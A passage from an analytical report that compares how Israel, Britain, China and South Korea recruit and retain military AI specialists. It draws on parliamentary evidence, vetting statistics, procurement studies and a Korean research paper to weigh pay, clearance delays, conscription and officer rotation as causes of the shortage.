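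Many of the builders later join or start companies. Sariel founded an AI company, Alma Labs, in February 2026 and is already seeking government business, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF*, citing the newspaper Globes. The Jerusalem Post reported in August that recruitment at Israeli defense technology firms had risen by 20%. When an officer leaves, the military may end up buying the same expertise back at commercial prices.

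### Britain speeds up vetting

Britain has no conscription, so its Ministry of Defence (MOD) has to compete for staff much as the Pentagon does. The House of Commons Defence Committee heard that MOD salaries for AI specialists were well below the market rate (*Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, 2025). The war historian Lawrence Freedman had told another parliamentary committee that some people would "almost halve their pay" by moving from a private company to an important technology job in the civil service.

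Defense companies weren't competitive either. Witnesses told the committee that companies bid against one another on price, which holds down what they can pay engineers. Toby Breckon, a computer vision professor at Durham University, said only a small number of British computer science graduates enter the defense sector. His postgraduate students often found well-paid jobs elsewhere, with flexible hours and the freedom to publish. Higher salaries would help defense companies compete on pay, but not on hours or publishing.

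The MOD now pays some specialists an allowance. The Ministry of Defence's *Principal Technical Architect* (2026), a job advertisement from February, offers £72,840 plus a digital skills allowance of up to £18,000, about 25% of the salary. A senior official told the Defence Committee that this pay framework matches the median private salary. That may be enough to hire a competent network engineer, but an AI specialist with several offers can probably expect more than the median.

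Britain pays much more for its top AI job than the US pay ceiling allows most civil servants to earn. The Ministry of Defence's *Chief Artificial Intelligence & Data Officer* (2026) advertised £185,000 a year plus a bonus of up to £25,000. The salary alone exceeds the US ceiling at recent exchange rates, though one well-paid leader can't build much without a team.

British vetting has changed much more than pay has. In 2022, United Kingdom Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, fell far short of its targets. The table's figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Developed Vetting is the check for the most sensitive access.

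| Check | Target | Earlier in 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed Vetting | 85% within 95 days | 7% (April) | 54% |
| Security Check and Counter Terrorist Check | 85% within 25 days | 15% (September) | 36% |

The service finished a recovery program in April 2024, and in November 2025 a minister told Parliament that it was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)). Another answer confirmed in April 2026 that it still was (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). But the government cited national security and refused to say how long the slowest applicants had waited. A service can meet an 85% target while the other 15% of applicants wait a year, and engineers with relatives or former jobs abroad may well be in that 15%.

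If Britain's 2022 vetting targets still apply, most people who need its highest clearance get it in about three months. That looks much faster than the US average of eight months for company employees seeking Top Secret clearance, though the two countries check different things and may measure the wait from different points. British vetting doesn't automatically exclude foreign nationals, but employers can reserve sensitive jobs for citizens. The Defence Committee heard that the number of foreigners in British AI can cause difficulties on sensitive projects.

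Small companies have continued to complain about clearances since the recovery. At a hearing in March 2025, industry leaders blamed shortages of skilled workers and lengthy clearances for some of their trouble meeting demand (UK Defence Journal's *British defence industry warns of skills shortages*). A summary of the hearing by Beyond the Vote (2025) describes the same "catch-22" that American startups face when they seek their first classified contract. In April 2026, a minister responded to a similar concern by saying that companies usually don't need a clearance before they start bidding, according to Parallel Parliament. The companies and the minister could both be right, since a company without a clearance can be free to bid for public contracts and still never hear about the secret ones.

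To work with sensitive data, companies also need approval for their computer systems, as well as clearances for their staff. Faculty, a British AI company, told the Defence Committee that staff vetting had recently improved, making it easier to hire engineers. But it still had difficulty getting its computer systems approved, which it called "a key blocker" to using even moderately sensitive data.

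The skills shortage has outlasted the worst vetting delays. In May 2026, a senior official wrote to Parliament about the government's plan to raise digital specialists from 5% to 10% of the civil service by 2030 (Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)). That target covers the whole civil service, so it doesn't show how short of AI specialists the MOD is. The Defence Committee found very little information on what AI skills the MOD thought it needed, and recommended that the MOD map the gaps. The MOD is also trying to cut its civil service costs by at least 10% by 2030, and told Parliament in February that it couldn't say how many jobs were vacant (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026)).

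Even the experts the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has may be in the wrong place. Witnesses described "pocket experts" scattered around the ministry. The research institute RAND Europe said most technical knowledge was in the defense laboratory and the Defence AI Centre, while officials elsewhere decided what to buy. Under a 2024 policy on dependable AI, each part of the MOD has named a senior officer to oversee its responsible use of AI. It is hard to tell how well this works, because the MOD doesn't routinely comment on how its AI projects perform (Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026)).

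### China buys from private companies

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets AI from state-owned defense groups, universities and private companies. Companies that want classified contracts need a government secrecy qualification, roughly comparable to a US facility clearance. Chinese law allows conscription, but the PLA relies largely on volunteers.

Procurement records give the best public view of who supplies military AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 AI contracts. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. A second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned groups and their institutes remained leading suppliers, but about three-quarters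 of the organizations with at least two contracts reported no state ownership.

Buying from private companies lets the PLA use engineers who earn commercial salaries, so a gap between military and civilian pay may matter less. State defense companies also have a steady source of recruits. Another CSET study, from 2020, found that about three-quarters of the university graduates these companies hired came from seven universities with long-standing ties to the defense industry.

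Chinese military writers complain about a shortage of talent. Since about 2015, official publications have criticized the "five incapables," meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Articles in the People's Liberation Army's newspaper have also called for more people who understand both AI and combat. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese journal articles and found experts also worried about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing.

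These writings show that Chinese experts see problems like the Pentagon's, but are weak evidence about the cause. The "five incapables" concern commanders more than programmers, and a military writer may exaggerate a shortage to win a bigger budget. Purchasing records show who won public contracts, but they leave out the most secret work and don't show whether the products were any good. China also has no public equivalent of the detailed GAO reports on the F-35.

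### South Korea moves its officers around

South Korea, like Israel, has conscription. Most able-bodied men serve for at least 18 months, though some science graduates can do research instead. Yet *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from a leading technical university and a defense institute, describes a shortage of AI experts in military modeling and simulation, the software that armed forces use to rehearse battles.

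They give two causes for it. The first is a widening pay gap between large companies and the military, which draws skilled developers away. The second is that the armed forces frequently move officers to new jobs, so few stay in AI long enough to become experts. A pay raise wouldn't solve the second problem, because officers would still have to move. Rotation helps future generals, who need to know several parts of the army, but it is a poor way to train someone to maintain a complicated model.

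Security rules hinder even researchers who already have access. They work on closed networks, and to bring in a publicly available model they need approval from many officials and have to prove that it poses no risk of viruses or hacking. If something goes wrong, they are held responsible. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes researchers cautious and leads them to stick with familiar methods. Fear of being blamed could also make a researcher slower to report a security mistake, although the paper doesn't examine that.

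The data can also be one-sided. The military may have plenty of data about its own drones but very little about the enemy's, so simulations of how enemy drones behave could be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues want the military to work more closely with companies such as Naver and Samsung, which would give it access to better-paid engineers. They acknowledge that sharing data with companies could lead to leaks.

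Their account is plausible, but it includes no figures for the pay gap, the number of vacancies or how long officers stay in a job. It also covers only one kind of software and has no test results to show whether the shortage has made the simulations worse.

### What four countries can show

The four countries differ in ways that make it possible to test simple explanations for the American difficulties.

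| Country | Main difference from the United States | Difficulty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Conscription supplies young programmers at low pay | Keeping experienced officers |
| Britain | Vetting service says it meets its targets, and some specialists get an allowance | Too few digital specialists, and unclear AI needs |
| China | Many private suppliers and close ties to selected universities | Complaints about talent, data and testing |
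| South Korea | Conscription, with frequent moves for career officers | Few long-serving AI experts |

Through conscription, Israel seems to get the young people it wants for its technology units despite low starting pay, but it then has to compete for them when they are 21 or 25. Conscription therefore only postpones the pay problem. South Korea's experience suggests that conscription also isn't enough unless the military puts people with the right skills in the right jobs and keeps them there.

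Slow vetting is probably not the only cause of Britain's shortage, which would otherwise have eased a lot after 2024. It may have eased somewhat, since Faculty found it easier to hire engineers, but the government still wants to double its share of digital specialists. Pay and vetting could each explain much of a shortage, but not all of it. Demand has also grown quickly. A former Israeli defense official said that the IDF had added AI to 30% of its systems within a year of the October 2023 attack (The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official*), and a military that expands its use of AI that fast could run short of experts under almost any hiring rules.

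Four cases with such poor data can't answer this question. The countries differ in size, wealth and how close they are to war, and each describes its shortage differently. None publishes accident rates for military AI that would allow a safety comparison. Studying Britain over time could provide a better test, because its vetting times changed so sharply. The MOD could compare how many AI specialists turned down or abandoned cleared jobs in 2022 and in 2025, adjust for changes in pay, and use uncleared government technology jobs as a control group.
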